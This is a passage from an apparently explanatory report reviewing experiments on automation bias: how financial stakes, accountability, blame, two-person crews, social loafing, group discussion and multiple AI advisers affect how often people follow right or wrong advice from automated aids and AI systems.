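With money at stake, people with AI gave more right answers in all three studies. They also asked for advice less often, 4.53 times out of six compared with 5.27 in Study 3. In Study 4 everyone saw the advice, so the improvement must come from people who saw it and answered differently. Marcoccia and colleagues conclude that money made people more willing to override the AI, and they compare this to the drop in errors among students who were held accountable in Skitka's research.

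Financial stakes reduced wrong answers among people with AI by eight to 13 points, but they also reduced wrong answers among people without AI by four to nine points. With stakes, the extra wrong answers that came with the AI (last column) went from 34 points to 35 in Study 2, from 47 to 44 in Study 3 and from 54 to 45 in Study 4. Money therefore reduced the harm from the AI only a little, if at all. Even with money at stake, people with AI declined far fewer questions than people who had no AI and nothing at stake.

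The payment rule shows why people with AI kept answering. When a right answer gains *g* and a wrong one costs *l*, answering pays only if the chance of being right is greater than

*l* ÷ (*g* + *l*)

If a correct answer earns ten cents and a wrong one loses ten cents, answering is worthwhile only when the chance of being right is above 50%. In Study 2, participants with AI and money at stake rated their confidence at 73.5 out of 100 on average, above that threshold, but they were right on 17% of the questions. Those without AI rated their confidence at 37.7. Raising both amounts to a dollar would leave the threshold at 50%, so more people would decline to answer only if the higher stakes also made them less sure of the AI's answer.

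### What extra effort can find

Higher stakes seem to have made people more careful in all three experiments, but the extra care helped only with the film questions, possibly because people had some means of judging those answers for themselves. In a choice between two answers, a person who thinks the AI is more likely to be right should follow it whether the payment is ten cents or ten pounds. A larger payment can improve the result only by making people work harder, and that helps only if the work can give them a better idea of which answer is right.

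With the hotel reviews there was little to find. When Haduong and Smith asked how participants had judged them, 24 said they had looked for typos, grammar and punctuation, and 23 had considered how specific the review was. These are reasonable methods, but participants who spent longer on their first answers hardly improved. The film questions are different, because people often either remember a detail or do not. In Study 3 and Study 4, money did not improve the answers of people without AI, so it did not help anyone remember more. But it seems to have led some people with AI to use what they already remembered in place of the AI's answer. (They may also have looked up answers elsewhere, which the researchers did not record. If money encouraged that, though, people without AI should have improved too.)

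The X-ray result is harder to explain, because participants could check each image by looking for symptoms, much as Lyell's students could look up a drug, so extra effort should have helped. Johnson suggests that the images were complex enough to leave people unsure of their own judgement, and that under pressure they deferred to the AI. He also mentions that they may have felt less responsible because they shared the decision. The creatures' positions varied more in the test than in the tutorial, which may have made the symptoms harder to recognise.

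The effect of a bonus could also depend on people's opinion of the AI. A larger bonus gives them more reason to follow the AI if they think it is better than they are, and more reason to ignore it if they think it is worse. None of the researchers asked participants, for each decision, who was more likely to be right. The ratings of general trust do not fit this idea well. Johnson's two groups trusted the AI equally. In the hotel experiment, participants who trusted it more were less likely to take good advice and more likely to resist bad advice, the opposite of what one would expect. A better test would be to tell some participants that the AI is right 90% of the time and others that it is right 60% of the time, and vary the stakes in both groups.

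All three experiments rewarded only results. No experiment from 2025 or 2026 seems to have compared process with outcome accountability among people using AI advice, although earlier work on accountability suggests that judging people on their method often helps more than judging them on results. The three tasks give some idea of where it might help. A participant who expected to explain an X-ray diagnosis would have a procedure to follow and could name the two symptoms. With the hotel reviews, a participant could describe a careful search for typos and still be right only about half the time. With the films, participants could explain little beyond "I remember it" or "the AI told me", but having to say the second aloud might embarrass some of them into admitting that they don't know.

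### Valuing a house for a lender

A person who reads an answer may care how it looks, which does not affect a bonus. Aghazadeh, Lambert and Ulla (2023), in *Differences in Algorithm Reliance for Operating and Reporting Decisions*, compared decisions made for internal use with figures reported to outsiders. They were interested in managers, but their participants were 410 online workers who imagined owning a house. Some estimated its value to decide whether to sell it (an operating decision), while others estimated it for a small business loan application that a loan officer would read (a reporting decision).

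Each participant studied photographs and the prices of similar houses, estimated a house's value, received advice and then gave a final estimate. The advice came from a valuation algorithm for some participants and an estate agent for others, and was always 6% below the participant's first estimate. Half of the participants also read that 90% of the adviser's valuations were accurate to within $5,000. The researchers scored how far people moved towards the advice on a scale from 0 to 1, much as Rosbach did.

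When people were not told the algorithm's accuracy rate, they moved 53% of the way towards its figure when deciding whether to sell and 72% when reporting to a lender. If their first estimate was $300,000 and the algorithm's was $282,000, their final estimates would average about $290,500 in the first case and $287,000 in the second. When they were told the accuracy rate, they moved 65% and 70% of the way, so reporting to a lender mattered mainly when people did not know how good the algorithm was.

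Reporting to a lender seems to have made the algorithm in particular more attractive. People moved 0.58 of the way towards the estate agent's figure when reporting, and the published averages imply about 0.57 when they were deciding whether to sell. If they had only wanted a lower figure, because a lender objects to a value that is too high, they should have moved further towards the estate agent's figure too. Aghazadeh and colleagues had not predicted this comparison, however. They think people wanted to appear objective. In a follow-up with 101 people, 54% of those told to be objective chose the algorithm as their adviser, compared with 37% of those told to be accurate, but that difference could be chance (p = 0.07).

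The extra reliance did not improve the estimates. The researchers calculated the advice from each participant's own first figure, so it contained no information about the house. The pressure in the experiment was also mild, and participants had far less to lose than a manager who signs a company's accounts. People reporting to a lender rated their concern about justifying their use of the advice at 3.82 out of 7, and those deciding whether to sell rated it at 3.44.

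### Blame after the fact

In Douer and Meyer (2020), *Judging One's Own or Another Person's Responsibility in Interactions With Automation*, one member of each pair of participants did a decision task with an automated system while the other watched. The researchers asked both how responsible the user was for the outcome. They concluded that outside observers may blame users for bad outcomes even when the users were right to trust the system.

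*Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (Douer and Meyer, 2019) measures a person's contribution as the average share of the outcome that came only from the human. By this measure, an operator who gets all information through the system and always accepts its verdict contributes almost nothing. Accepting the verdict may also be the best decision if the system is better than the operator, but after an accident, someone who sees only that outcome may still ask why the operator did nothing.

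*Not in Control, but Liable?* similarly describes seven experiments in which 2,668 people attributed more responsibility for an accident to the occupants of driverless cars than to the passenger of an ordinary taxi, although neither could steer. People also blame the drivers of partly automated cars for crashes they could not reasonably have avoided, according to *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes*. In *The Conflict Between People's Urge to Punish AI and Legal Systems*, participants considered a supervisor more responsible when the AI was supervised than when it was fully autonomous. Appointing someone to watch a system may therefore increase the blame they can expect, whether or not watching gives them any real control.

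Expected blame can push people in either direction. Suppose a user disagrees with an aid and thinks there is a probability *d* that the aid is wrong. Let *F* be the blame for following a wrong aid and *O* the blame for overriding a right one. Following carries less expected blame when *d* × *F* is less than (1 − *d*) × *O*, which means when

*d* < *O* ÷ (*O* + *F*)

If both kinds of mistake bring equal blame, a user minimizes both blame and mistakes by following the aid unless it is more likely wrong than right. If overriding a right aid brings three times as much blame as following a wrong one, following the aid minimizes blame until the chance that it is wrong reaches 75%. Between 50% and 75%, avoiding blame therefore leads to commission errors, because the user follows an aid that is probably wrong. If following a wrong aid brings three times as much blame as overriding a right one, the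 threshold falls to 25%. A user who thinks the aid has a 30% chance of being wrong would then override it, and would be mistaken 70% of the time.

The house experiment resembles the case where overriding the algorithm is dangerous, because people seem to have expected a lender to prefer its figure. Auditors often behave as if following an algorithm is dangerous. Aghazadeh and colleagues cite studies in which auditors gave less weight to advice from algorithms than from people, especially when they faced a high risk of inspection. An inspector who finds an error may accept "I consulted a specialist" more readily than "I used the software". Either response can be rational for the individual even if it leads to more mistakes overall. Haduong and Smith describe a 2023 survey of managers by Gazit, Arazy and Hertz, in which the pressure of responsibility overrode logical reasoning and led to less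 appropriate use of AI. But the managers reported what they would do, and the researchers did not observe their decisions.

Whether people are blamed more for wrongly overriding a machine or for wrongly following it probably depends on what observers consider normal. In three studies with 628 people, Meier, Wylie and Laham (*Who's to Blame?*) found that participants blamed whichever party broke a norm, human or machine, and that blaming one reduced the blame on the other. If a hospital's rule is that doctors accept the software's reading unless they write down a reason, a doctor who overrides it has broken the routine and has to defend the decision alone. A doctor who copies the software has to explain why if the rule is to read the scan first.

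## Two-person crews compared with one person

Most people in the experiments so far worked alone with the aid, but an airliner has two pilots, and a control room usually has several operators. A second person should make it more likely that someone notices when the aid is wrong. However, people tend to put less effort into a task when others share it, which psychologists call social loafing. If both crew members do this, they may do no better than one person.

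Skitka found support in earlier research for expecting a second person to either improve or worsen monitoring. In 1920 Allport reported that 93% of his participants thought of more word associations in company than alone. Robert Zajonc later proposed that the presence of others strengthens whatever a person is most inclined to do. Skitka assumed that people who monitor a system are most inclined to attend to it, so a colleague should make them more watchful. But if their strongest habit is to respond to the aid's messages, a colleague would strengthen that habit. In 1989 Harkins and Szymanski found that people in groups of three thought of only 75% as many uses for an object as they did alone. They also made more than twice as many errors as they did alone when watching a screen for brief flashes, a task that resembles monitoring an automated system.

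### The arithmetic of a second checker

If two people each miss 30% of an aid's failures, and their misses are unrelated, both will miss 9% of the failures (0.3 × 0.3). Engineers duplicate machine parts for the same reason. Cymek, Jahn and Manzey (2016) explain in *Monitoring and Cross-Checking Automation* that if a part fails one time in ten, adding an independent copy reduces the system's failure rate to one in a hundred.

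Two people who watch the same aid tend to miss the same failures. When the aid gives no message, neither has a prompt to look, and both may be busy at the same moment. Suppose a quarter of the failures occur in such conditions, and each person misses 90% of those but only 10% of the rest. Each person misses 30% overall (0.25 × 0.9 + 0.75 × 0.1), and the pair misses 21% (0.25 × 0.81 + 0.75 × 0.01), compared with 9% if their misses were fully independent.

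| | Failures missed |
|---|---|
| One person | 30% |
| Two people whose misses are unrelated | 9% |
| Two people who struggle with the same quarter of failures | 21% |
| Two people who always miss the same failures | 30% |

The shared weak spot removes more than half of the gain from adding a second person, and social loafing would reduce that gain further. If the two people's misses are unrelated, each would have to miss 55% of failures before the pair did as badly as one person who misses 30%. If their misses are as closely related as in the third row, each would have to miss only about 40%.

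Cymek and colleagues describe Scott Sagan's 2004 argument that adding people to a safety task could make it less safe. In his example, each additional person lowers everyone's reliability by about 15%, so crews of two or three do better than one person, but larger crews eventually do worse. This happens if, for instance, one person working alone catches 90% of failures and each addition lowers everyone's rate by 15 percentage points. Two or three people together then catch about 94%, four catch 91% and five catch 83%.

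A second checker also adds false alarms. If each person wrongly objects to 5% of the aid's correct recommendations, and either person's objection is enough to stop work, a pair will stop work on almost 10% of them.

### Student crews

Skitka tested crews in the same flight simulation she had used with students working alone. The 144 students formed 48 two-person crews and 48 one-person crews. They flew four trials, in which the aid failed to announce six events and gave six wrong directives.

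In each pair, one student was randomly assigned to be the pilot and the other the co-pilot. The pilot did the tracking task and pressed all the buttons. The co-pilot helped watch the gauges and the map, and also had 75 two-digit multiplication problems to solve, which stood in for a real co-pilot's other duties. Skitka told both students they were responsible for monitoring.

For half of all crews, the aid added the word "Verify" to every directive. In the same experiment, Skitka compared three kinds of training. Only the training that explained omission and commission errors reduced the number of wrong directives followed (2.59, against 3.84 after the normal training), and it did not affect omission errors.

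On average, crews made 1.85 of six possible omission errors and 3.25 of six possible commission errors. Neither crew size nor the word "Verify" had a significant effect on either kind of error. In the published article, *Automation bias and errors* (2000), Skitka and colleagues likewise report that teams and individuals were equally likely to make each kind of error.

*Complacency and bias in human use of automation* concludes that training and instructions cannot prevent automation bias, and that it affects teams as well as individuals. Skitka's results fit that conclusion only in the sense that training did not eliminate the bias. The trained crews still followed 43% of the wrong directives, but this was a third fewer than crews with the normal training followed. Skitka counted only errors in this experiment, so the trained crews may also have ignored more of the correct directives.

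The finding about crew size rules out a large benefit from a second person but not a modest one. If crew members missed events independently, and a pair missed an event only when both members did, the overall average of 1.85 misses would have come from about 2.6 by students working alone and 1.1 by pairs. The published spread of the scores implies a standard error of about 0.37 for the difference between the two kinds of crew, so the experiment would almost certainly have detected that gap of 1.5, but would have failed to detect a gap half that size about half the time.

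The multiplication problems make the result harder to interpret. According to the attention account, people neglect an automated system when other tasks compete with it, and Skitka gave the co-pilots a competing task that kept their eyes off the screen. A student working alone had no multiplication to do. The experiment therefore compared one busy person with two people busy in different ways, so we can't tell how much a co-pilot with nothing else to do would have noticed.

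A co-pilot who noticed a gauge in the red also had to tell the pilot, who had ten seconds to press the button. Nobody recorded what each student saw. The pairs may have missed events because both students made less effort, because the co-pilot was calculating, or because a warning came too late. Cymek and colleagues similarly argue that without a measure of each person's monitoring, it is difficult to say whether social loafing was involved.

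### Airline crews

While Skitka was testing students, her colleagues at NASA Ames ran a related study with professional pilots in a flight simulator, almost certainly the one that Mosier, Skitka, Dunbar and McDonnell published in 2001 as *Aircrews and Automation Bias*. According to Skitka, it tested only two-person crews, with no pilots flying alone for comparison. She designed the student experiment mainly to provide that comparison.

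Automation bias persisted among the professional crews in the 2001 study. Cymek and colleagues cite the study as evidence that teams had no obvious advantage over individuals, but it did not include pilots flying alone. The comparison therefore has to draw on other experiments, such as the simulator trials in which pilots flying alone shut down a healthy engine, and those pilots may have faced different failures with different instructions. The 2001 study shows that having a trained colleague in the next seat does not eliminate the errors, but not whether it reduces them.

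Comparing pairs directly with individuals would be more informative with pilots than with students. Airline pilots learn to check each other's actions and to speak up, while Skitka's student pairs had five minutes of practice together. If pairs of pilots did better than single pilots on the same flights, that would suggest the student crews lacked teamwork skills.

### Two people checking a chemical plant

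In studies published in 2007 and 2013, Domeinski, Manzey and their colleagues at the Technical University of Berlin measured how often each person checked the automation, which Skitka could not do. They compared people who believed they were working alone with people who believed that a partner was monitoring the same system. Those who believed they had a partner checked the automation significantly less and ran a higher risk of omission errors. But the researchers did not compare the pair's combined checks with those of one person. The people working alone had checked almost everything, which left a pair little room to do better.

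Cymek and colleagues compared two-person crews with people working alone in a 2016 experiment. The 36 participants, nearly all students, ran a simulated chemical plant control room for 48 minutes. They ordered chemicals, which took mental arithmetic, and exchanged coolant by opening and closing valves. They also supervised an automated system that reported the state of a series of reaction chambers and what it intended to do about each, such as lowering the temperature. To check a report fully, a participant had to click on two readings. If the participant did nothing for five seconds, the system moved on to the next chamber.

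Participants in one group each did all three tasks alone. Those in the other group did the ordering and coolant tasks alone but shared the monitoring with a partner at the next workstation, behind a divider. The partners could not talk or see each other's checks. The researchers told them that only the team's result would count and that both would get credit for any error either of them caught.

| | Chambers fully checked, of 144 |
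|---|---|
| A person working alone | 112.28 |
| Each member of a pair | 84.56 |
| A pair, counting each chamber that either member checked | 125.00 |

People with a partner checked about a quarter fewer chambers than people working alone (p = 0.03). Together, the pair checked more chambers than one person, but the difference was not significant (p = 0.18). Cymek and colleagues conclude that social loafing fully cancelled the possible gain from a second person.

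Their figures do not support such a strong conclusion. If each partner had checked as much as a person working alone, and chosen chambers independently, the pair would have covered about 137 of the 144 chambers, a gain of 25 over one person. The actual pairs covered 125, so loafing seems to have eliminated about half of the possible gain. The published test implies a 95% confidence interval for the gain of roughly −6 to 31, which includes both no gain and the full 25. The correct interval is probably wider, because the test seems to have counted each pair's score twice, once for each member.

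The pairs' loss came from checking less, not from unusually frequent overlap between partners' checks. Two people who each check 59% of chambers at random would together cover about 120 chambers, slightly fewer than these pairs did. The sharing arrangement may have encouraged participants to check less, because a partner's check helped the team as much as their own. They may have used the time saved to order chemicals and exchange coolant, but the researchers did not report how well they did those tasks.

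People working alone and people with a partner did not differ significantly in how motivated or responsible they felt, or in how well they thought they had done. An employer therefore could not rely on asking staff whether they are putting in less effort. People with a partner checked slightly less as the session went on, while people working alone checked slightly more, and most of the pairs' advantage came in the first two of the 12 four-minute blocks. The automation never failed, so the experiment measured checking but not errors.

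### When effort falls and when it holds

*Redundant Automation Monitoring* (Cymek, 2018) reports two experiments that included failures and varied how partners expected to be evaluated. Some pairs expected only a team evaluation, as in the 2016 study, while others expected each person to receive individual feedback on their performance afterwards.

Partners who expected only a team evaluation checked less and found 25% fewer failures than people working alone. Even as pairs, they did no better than one person. Partners who expected individual feedback checked and detected failures about as well as people working alone, and as pairs they did better than one person.

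Whether a 25% loss per person cancels the gain from a second checker depends partly on how many failures one person finds alone. If one person finds 60%, two loafing partners would each find 45%, and together they would find 70% if their misses were unrelated. Under the same assumption, if one person finds 89%, each partner would find 67%, and the pair would also find 89%. So a second checker who relaxes can still help where people working alone miss a lot, but adds nothing, or makes the result slightly worse, where they already catch nearly everything.

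Individual feedback is a form of accountability, and it had the same effect that Skitka found when she told students they would have to answer for their accuracy. The effect also fits Karau and Williams's argument, in their 1993 review of research on social loafing, that people work hard in a group to the extent that they expect their own effort to affect a result they value. *Lean back or lean in?* (2023), another Berlin paper, lists the conditions that Karau and Williams found to increase loafing: nobody can evaluate the individual, the task seems unimportant, a colleague performs well, or members of the group all contribute the same thing. A second check of a reliable system can easily meet all four conditions.

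The same paper describes an experiment in which a colleague's good performance did reduce checking. Cymek and Manzey (2022) had two people check the quality of chemical products one after the other. The second person, who could see that the first made hardly any mistakes, checked less and less over time and missed more of the remaining defects than people who checked alone.

*Lean back or lean in?* tested whether this also happens when the first checker is a machine. Forty-two students searched images of circuit boards for defects. About half worked alone, and the others received boards that a robot had apparently already marked for defects. The robot marked every defect in the first three of four blocks but missed five in the last. On average, people working alone found 4.2 of those five, and people working after the robot found 3.3. The reported p-value of 0.029 appears to come from a one-tailed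 test, and a two-tailed test would give about 0.07.

Both groups looked at about 90% of each image and spent equally long on it, so search records would not have revealed a difference in attention. The researchers suggest that people who worked after the robot kept up the routine of moving the mouse across the image but took in less of what they saw. Something similar may have happened to the many students in Lyell's study who opened the right drug reference and still followed the false alert.

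The robot still made the whole inspection much better. People working alone missed about 19 of the 96 defects, while the robot and a person together missed about two, assuming that people left the robot's correct marks in place. They would have missed about one if people had searched as well after the robot as they did alone. Loafing behind a good first checker adds few missed defects on average, but it matters more when the defects that the first checker misses are the dangerous ones.

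It is unclear how far these laboratory results apply to work. The Berlin researchers suspect that social loafing is stronger in real jobs, because participants in an experiment assume that somebody is watching them. Hüffmeier, Hertel and colleagues concluded nearly the opposite in a 2022 review, finding that members of real groups often work harder than they would alone. The University of Münster's *Teamarbeit und Synergie in Gruppen*, a page on Hertel's research, gives people's sense that others depend on their contribution as a central cause. Both views may be right, but for different tasks. A surgeon and an anaesthetist depend on each other because neither can do the other's job, whereas a second person who repeats a check is there in case the first one fails and has good reason to feel dispensable.

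### What an independent second check needs

A second checker has to be able to see the evidence without relying on the aid or the first person. In the chemical plant simulation, that evidence was the temperature and pressure readings rather than the automation's report on them. If both people start from the same report, anything misleading in it can mislead both. It helps if the second checker reaches an answer before seeing the aid's output or the first person's decision. When people discuss their answers and give them together, one person's mistake can spread to the other.

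The second person also needs to be free to check when it matters most. A co-pilot who is doing arithmetic when a gauge goes red is not checking that gauge. If both people are busiest at the same moments, such as during a landing or an emergency, they will both miss things when a second check would be most useful. Giving one of them no other task during those periods would help more than asking both to be vigilant.

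A two-person crew needs effort as well as independence, because two people who both stop looking can be independent and still miss nearly everything. The Berlin results suggest recording each person's checks and telling people how they did individually. Recording clicks is not enough, because the students who worked after the robot searched as thoroughly as the others but found less. The record should also include the failures each person caught or missed. Real failures of a good system are rare, so an employer would have to insert some deliberately.

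An employer could also insert failures to test whether the two people's checks are independent. Suppose it inserts 100, and one person misses 20 while the other misses 30. If their misses are unrelated, they should have about six in common. If they have 15 in common, something they share, such as the display, the timing of their work or their trust in the aid, is causing both to miss them, and the employer should look for it before adding a third checker.

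## Groups that discuss an AI recommendation

Partners in the Berlin chemical plant experiment watched the same automation but could not talk to each other. Juries, medical teams and hiring committees usually talk before they decide, so a member who has noticed a mistake in an AI's advice can point it out to the others. But if nobody feels sure, the group may settle on the AI's answer because it is the easiest one to agree on.

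### Predicting whether a defendant will reoffend

*Are Two Heads Better Than One in AI-Assisted Decision Making?* (Chiang, Lu and colleagues, 2023) compared groups with individuals who had the same AI advice. The 326 participants, recruited on a website for small paid tasks, read profiles of real defendants from Florida and predicted whether each would commit another crime within two years. Each profile gave eight facts, such as age, race, earlier offences and the current charge, and appeared next to the prediction of COMPAS, a commercial program that several US states have used to estimate this risk.

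Everyone first practised on eight cases, for which they saw the COMPAS predictions and learned the true outcomes. COMPAS was right on five. Participants then judged six more cases, with a 40-cent bonus for each correct answer. Individuals decided alone, while groups discussed each case in a chat room and had to agree on one prediction. The first message in every chat came from a "risk analysis bot" and gave the COMPAS prediction, so nobody had to form an opinion before seeing it.

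The groups started with three people, but 43 of the 92 shrank to two because members dropped out or stopped responding. Another 22 people waited more than five minutes for partners and did the task alone, bringing the individual condition to 93 people. Assignment was therefore not fully random, although participants in the two conditions had performed alike in practice.

| | Individuals | Groups |
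|---|---|---|
| Correct predictions | 55.3% | 57.8% |
| Agreed with COMPAS when it was right | 63% | 76% |
| Agreed with COMPAS when it was wrong | 53% | 68% |
| Confidence after rejecting a wrong prediction, out of 5 | 3.81 | 4.09 |

Groups followed the program more than individuals did, whether it was right or wrong, and were no better at telling right predictions from wrong ones. Individuals' agreement was ten points higher for right predictions than for wrong ones, and groups' agreement was eight points higher. Accuracy did not differ significantly between groups and individuals (p = 0.45), with a 95% confidence interval for the groups' advantage of roughly −4 to 9 points.

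Groups and individuals were similarly accurate because COMPAS was right on only 57% of the study's cases. Groups were 13 points more accurate than individuals when it was right and 15 points less accurate when it was wrong, so following it more improves accuracy only if it is right more than about 54% of the time. If people behaved the same way with a program that was right 80% of the time, groups would be correct on 67% of cases and individuals on 60%. If the program were right 40% of the time, groups would be correct on 50% and individuals on 53%.

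The experiment did not include groups without COMPAS, so it can't show whether discussion made people more susceptible to the program or changed their answers in some other way. In a pilot study, individuals working without COMPAS were right on 47.5% of the cases and gave the same answer as the program on 42.3%. The equivalent figures for groups are unknown.

Individuals were less confident when they went against COMPAS, but groups were not. The only significant difference in confidence was in the last row of the table, and it was barely significant (p = 0.047). After learning the outcome of each case, participants also divided the credit or blame for their prediction on a pie chart. When the prediction was right, individuals gave themselves about 55% of the credit and COMPAS about 45%. Group members gave roughly a third each to themselves, COMPAS and their teammates, so relative to an equal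 share, COMPAS got slightly more credit from groups than from individuals. When the prediction was wrong, groups did not shift significantly more blame to COMPAS. Participants gave these answers after the decisions, so the answers don't show how responsible people felt during the discussion. The test also seems to have treated every answer from every participant as independent, which would make the differences in credit look more certain than they are.

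### How a discussion corrects or spreads an error

Chiang and colleagues read the groups' chat logs. Many discussions opened with someone agreeing or disagreeing with the AI's prediction, and some members reposted it to remind the others. In one group that could not agree, a member proposed to "just go with the machine", and another, who was unsure, offered to accept whatever the others decided.

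In another group, the first speaker thought the case could go either way and mentioned that COMPAS predicted a new crime. A second member objected that this was only the defendant's second offence and that the first had been as a juvenile. The other two agreed, and the group rejected the program's prediction. The researchers suspect that groups go along with the AI when everyone's opinion is weak and reject it when someone disagrees strongly.

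Using COMPAS to settle disagreements would be enough to explain the groups' extra reliance. Suppose two people each follow a wrong prediction 53% of the time, as individuals did, and their opinions are independent. Both will follow it in 28% of cases, both will reject it in 22%, and they will disagree in the other 50%. If they settled disagreements by tossing a coin, the pair would follow it 53% of the time, the same as one person. To reach the observed 68%, they would have to settle about 80% of disagreements in favour of COMPAS. The same calculation for right predictions gives 78%. Groups of three would have to settle a little over 70% of their disagreements that way in both cases. The rates are nearly the same for right and wrong predictions, which is what one would expect if groups used the program as a tiebreaker without finding out whether it was right. (Opinions about the same defendant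 are probably not independent, so there would be fewer disagreements to settle, and COMPAS would have to win an even larger share of them.)

This also explains why adding people to a discussion adds fewer independent opinions than it seems to. If three members have each adopted the AI's answer, they are repeating one source, but a member with contrary information has to argue against what may look like a consensus.

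Groups whose members think differently from one another might be less prone to this. The researchers used answers that participants had given earlier, without AI, to measure how much each person's predictions depended on the defendant's race and the seriousness of the charge. The 13 groups with the most varied members agreed with COMPAS on 60% of cases, compared with 75% for the other 79 groups (p = 0.03). But the more varied groups were no more accurate, and 13 groups are too few for a firm conclusion.

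### A language model as devil's advocate

A devil's advocate argues against a group's position to test it. People in this role are often unconvincing because they don't believe what they are saying, and they may worry about being disliked. In *Enhancing AI-Assisted Group Decision Making through LLM-Powered Devil's Advocate*, Chiang, Lu and colleagues (2024) used GPT-3.5-turbo as the devil's advocate, an OpenAI language model that was already well behind the best models of 2024.

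The 350 participants formed 120 groups and judged eight defendants. This time, each member made a prediction before seeing the AI's, and the group's decision was the majority of its members' final predictions. The researchers trained a new AI program on data that left out Black defendants with fewer than ten earlier adult offences. In the study, it was right on 37.5% of cases involving such defendants and 62.5% of the others, so groups had good reason to doubt it on some cases.

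The researchers varied whether the devil's advocate opposed the AI's prediction or the majority of the members' first predictions, and whether it posted three short criticisms at the start or took part throughout. The version that took part throughout classified each message as an analysis, a question or neither. If an analysis supported the position the devil's advocate had to oppose, it questioned the reasoning in a sentence or two. A fifth set of groups had no devil's advocate.

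Accuracy improved significantly only with the version that took part throughout and opposed the AI (p = 0.047). The improvement was 0.135 standard deviations, which is at most about seven percentage points, or half a case out of eight. With four versions compared against the same control groups, chance alone would produce at least one result this strong about one time in six. None of the versions significantly reduced reliance on wrong predictions. The best version's gain came mainly from the kinds of defendant the AI had been trained on, so it helped least with the kinds on which the AI performed worst.

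The advocate objected to right and wrong predictions alike, so a group could not tell from its objections whether the AI was wrong. The objections could only prompt people to examine the case more closely and say what they had noticed. Some participants ignored the advocate when it repeated itself. Groups with the most successful version wrote about 200 more words than groups without an advocate, but they also rated their own performance lowest and found their teammates' information less useful (3.82 out of 5, compared with 4.41 without an advocate). An employer who relied on staff feedback might therefore drop the one version that seemed to work.

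An advocate that opposed the majority had no significant effect on accuracy. The predictions had only two possible answers, so whenever the majority had rejected the AI's prediction, this advocate defended it.

A stronger language model would probably repeat itself less and argue better, but if it still had to oppose every prediction, it would also argue better against the correct ones. A devil's advocate might be more useful for helping a person with contrary information speak up. *Conversational Agents as Catalysts for Critical Thinking* (2025) describes an experiment on this problem with 48 people, in groups of three senior members and one junior member. It focuses on whether people feel safe, express their opinions and are satisfied with the process, rather than on how often they follow wrong advice.

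### Teams solving puzzles and answering trivia

More recent experiments suggest that groups do not always rely on AI more than individuals do. Natali, Marconi and colleagues (2026), in *Humans in the Group, Computers in the Coop*, gave 19 logic puzzles to 46 master's students, 22 working alone and 24 in six teams of four. A simulated chatbot answered 13 puzzles correctly, including the first nine, and six wrongly. Everyone first answered each puzzle alone. Some teams then discussed it before seeing the chatbot's answer, and others discussed it afterwards.

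Natali and colleagues conclude that teams relied on the AI less than individuals did, the opposite of the COMPAS result. They found that both performed better with the AI, but that discussion with other people helped more. The evidence is thin, because six teams made all the group decisions and one good puzzle solver could have changed a team's results. The experiment also took place before OpenAI released GPT-4o in 2024, and people then had more reason to expect a chatbot to fail at logic.

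The type of task may account for the disagreement. Someone who has solved a logic puzzle can show the others why the chatbot's answer is wrong, but nobody discussing a defendant can prove what that person will do in the next two years. The puzzle teams also had their own answers before they saw the AI's, while the COMPAS groups saw its prediction from the start.

*AI, Take the Wheel* (Gor, Sung and colleagues, 2026) studied 23 experienced quiz players in nine teams and found that AI answers rarely misled them. For part of the competition, each team agreed on an answer, then saw two AI systems' answers, with explanations and confidence scores, and discussed whether to change its own. The study's 16 systems used models such as GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet and answered between 30% and 80% of the questions correctly. Teams gave up a right answer for an AI's wrong one in 1.7% of cases, and failed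 to correct a wrong answer when an AI had the right one in 3.9%.

The 1.7% can't be compared with the 68% for groups with COMPAS, because the 68% also includes groups that would have made the same wrong prediction without COMPAS. No one played without teammates, so the study doesn't show whether it was discussion or expertise that protected the players.

Gor and colleagues also found that an AI system's agreement can entrench a team's mistake. When one of the two AI systems gave the same wrong answer as the team, the team failed to adopt the other system's correct suggestion 64.5% of the time. When neither the team nor the AI systems had the right answer at first, the team still reached it 5.5% of the time.

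### One person facing several AI advisers

In a group, it is hard to separate the effect of agreement from the effects of discussion and of wanting to get along with others. Tsuchiya and Baba (2026), in *More Isn't Always Better*, replaced the other people with AI advisers. In their main experiment, each of 260 participants recruited in Japan judged 50 cases with one, three or five advisers. The task was to predict whether someone earned more than $50,000, whether a defendant would reoffend, or whether someone on a speed date would want to meet their partner again.

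The advisers were separate decision trees, simple programs that make a prediction by working through a series of yes-or-no questions about a case. Each tree was right on 70% of the cases, and GPT-4o turned the reasoning behind its answers into short explanations. Participants gave an answer, read the advisers' answers one after another and then made a final decision.

People made more accurate decisions with three advisers than with one about income (73.7% against 70.6%) and dating (68% against 64%), but the difference was not significant for reoffending. Five advisers were not significantly better than one on any task. The table shows what people did when their first answer differed from the advice of a single adviser or the majority of three, as a percentage of such cases.

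| | One adviser | Three, all agreeing | Three, split two to one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kept a right answer against wrong advice: income | 49 | 21 | 60 |
| Reoffending | 73 | 42 | 75 |
| Dating | 56 | 32 | 65 |
| Switched from a wrong answer to right advice: income | 59 | 90 | 46 |
| Reoffending | 36 | 54 | 31 |
| Dating | 42 | 59 | 37 |

When all three advisers agreed, people gave up right answers much more often and corrected wrong ones more often. A single dissenting adviser reversed both effects. In the experiment with five advisers, one dissenter also made people less likely to switch in the reoffending and dating tasks, and a three-to-two split did not improve accuracy.

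Tsuchiya and Baba attribute these changes partly to conformity and partly to people counting votes. Counting votes could explain most of the pattern. If three advisers are each right 70% of the time and their errors are independent, a unanimous answer is right 93% of the time, while the majority in a two-to-one split is right 70% of the time, the same as one adviser. A sensible person would follow a unanimous panel more and treat a split one much like a single adviser, which is roughly what participants did. But the trees had learned from the same 500 cases, so their errors probably overlapped, making a unanimous answer right less than 93% of the time. People who treated the trees as independent would have relied on unanimous answers too much, even without social pressure.

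The evidence for social pressure is weaker. The researchers compared how often people switched with how much pressure they reported and how intelligent they thought the AI was. Only three of the 18 correlations were significant, although all three came from people with several advisers. In a second experiment, 88 new participants had three advisers with human faces, names and a conversational tone. These features would probably have strengthened a social effect, but they made no significant difference to how far people followed the advisers.

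The researchers also did not assign agreement, so the cases on which all three trees agreed may have differed in other ways from those on which they split. An experiment could separate conformity from vote-counting by showing everyone the same cases and the same three answers, while telling half of the participants that the advisers are copies of one program. Copies that agree provide no more evidence than one copy alone, so people who knew this and still gave in to three copies more often than to one would be conforming.

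## Review jobs with a high volume of cases

Tsuchiya and Baba's participants judged 50 cases with AI advice, and people in many of the other experiments judged fewer. In some jobs, people review hundreds of automated outputs every day. They may accept a wrong one because they have no time to check it, even if they are well rested, know the system makes mistakes and want to find them.

### Checking under a quota

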